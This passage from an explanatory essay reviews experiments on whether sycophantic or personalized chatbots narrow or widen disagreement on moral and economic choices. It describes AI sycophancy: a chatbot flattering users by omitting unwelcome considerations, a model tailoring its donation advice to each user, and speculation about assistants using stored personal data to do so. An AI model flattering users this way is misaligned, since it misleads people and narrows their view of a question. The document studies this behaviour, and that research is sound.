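With the ordinary chatbot, people on opposite sides share almost as many considerations as people on the same side. Overlap is low for everyone, mainly because a three-minute chat covers only a few points. With the more sycophantic chatbot, opposing users share far fewer considerations than like-minded ones, the pattern critics of personalization fear. The true overlap is probably higher, since some considerations are obvious enough to come up in nearly every conversation. The researchers could count it exactly from their roughly 10,000 transcripts.

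### Would people choose more flattery?

After each chat, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. This choice took effect for 1 percent of participants, so it was a real choice between products, though the stakes were very small.

The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 points lower on enjoyment, both on five-point scales. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, but this difference was only weakly significant. Across all chats, an average of 65 percent wanted the same chatbot again. The choice of model mattered more, as people were more than 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

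These results are compatible with experiments in which people preferred agreeable chatbots to neutral or critical ones, because both chatbots tested here were agreeable. Companies may already provide about as much validation as people want. But the experiment didn't include a less sycophantic version, so it can't show whether a balanced or questioning assistant would lose users to an ordinary one.

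People also wanted a chatbot's help less with moral tasks than with others, and more with complex tasks and those with correct answers. An ordinary assistant may therefore influence moral decisions less than decisions about tax bills, simply because people consult it less often about moral ones.

### Politics, quarrels and memory

Few of the thirty tasks involve a group that people belong to or oppose. Many are ordinary economic choices, and the one about a new law describes it as a joint effort by Democrats and Republicans. People can change their minds about how much water a farmer should save for autumn without letting anybody down, whereas doing so about abortion may mean disagreeing with friends, family or a church.

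Evidence from politics suggests the benefit may not carry over. When Hewitt and colleagues had people discuss policy proposals with ordinary chatbots, the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink. The party gap is a slightly different measure, since people in one party can lean different ways on a proposal, but it is closer to the divisions that worry most people. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or pride is at stake. They cite the experiments on political attitudes and Cheng and colleagues' work on personal quarrels, though the harmful chatbots in those studies had instructions to be sycophantic.

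The chatbot also had no memory, so its only information about people was what they typed during that conversation. This included their leaning, which the prepared message stated and which was the most useful fact for flattering them. A personalized assistant might also have information about their party, their religion and which arguments had annoyed them before. If it used this information to leave out unwelcome considerations, it would resemble the more sycophantic chatbot, and most of the narrowing could disappear.

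*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), a study of AI agents that make choices on people's behalf, supports the same conclusion. It found that generic agents pull people toward choices that are already common in the population, while personalized ones keep people more distinct from each other. But personalization also reduced the variety in each person's own choices.

### One adviser for everybody

Everyone in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment consulted one of two models from the same company, with nearly identical instructions, so some of the convergence may have come from using similar chatbots. If a chatbot tends to recommend giving about $1, people inclined to give more and people inclined to give less will both move toward $1, whether or not they learn anything from the other side.

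The gap between leanings can't show how much of this happened. Suppose one company's assistant steers all its users toward $1 and another company's steers all its users toward $2. People with opposite leanings have converged within each company, but the two companies' customers now disagree with each other. A measure that sorts people only by their original leaning will miss this new division.

Assistants from different companies may be similar enough to act as one adviser. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise strangers about real dilemmas. Before writing one piece of advice, some talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same three models.

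Right after the conversations, the people who had them favored personal interests, such as achievement, over social ones more than the readers did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the values questionnaire and went in nearly the same direction with all three models. It had largely faded by the next task. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's rankings of values, or the advice they wrote, had become more alike. As in the last row of the giving example, a whole population can shift in one direction without its members becoming more alike. Some of the shift may reflect extra time spent thinking, since the conversations took longer than the reading.

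An experiment on a real moral choice suggests that a single model may also give different people different advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Average donations were £25.8 among those who first discussed the decision with a GPT-5.5 chatbot, £28.3 among those who discussed it with another participant and £30.4 among those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not significant.

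When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.7 on average, close to the human advisers' average of £35.9. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated its users' perspectives. A single adviser that does this threatens variety less than it first appears to, but the original worry returns because it may tell different people different things. The study doesn't report whether people who began with opposite plans ended up closer together.

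### Is this convergence welcome?

Convergence is clearly good when a question has a correct answer and people move toward it, as they did in the tax task and others like it. On moral questions, it matters whether they moved because they learned a reason they had overlooked or because they deferred to the chatbot. They may have deferred, since in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, a verdict from ChatGPT moved people as much without an argument as with one.

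A shared adviser can also make everyone overlook the same thing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many people's decisions, including their mistakes, become correlated because they rely on one model. People who disagree normally notice some of each other's errors. If every assistant discussed autonomy and relief of suffering but never the duties of doctors, Ana and Ben could reach an agreement that neither would question.

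Assistants may also weaken the outlooks of particular communities. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) compared four models' responses with the advice that members of a Reddit relationship forum had endorsed on 11,565 posts. The models noticed many of the same problems but were much less likely to tell the poster to act on them. Their responses were validating and cautious, whereas the forum's advice was direct. Direct advice isn't necessarily wiser, but if everyone consulted the models instead of the forum, fewer people would see such advice and be able to judge it.

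Whether people need to agree also depends on the question. A country can have only one law on assisted dying, so it helps if Ana and Ben move closer for reasons they both understand. But they don't need to give the same share of their income to charity, and a society may learn more if people try different ways of being generous than if everyone gives the amount a chatbot suggests.

Researchers could separate learning from deference by varying what the chatbot provides. One version would raise considerations from both sides without recommending anything, and another would recommend an amount without giving reasons. If only the first version narrowed the gap, people would be converging because they had more considerations to draw on. If the second narrowed it just as much, they would mostly be copying the chatbot's recommendation.
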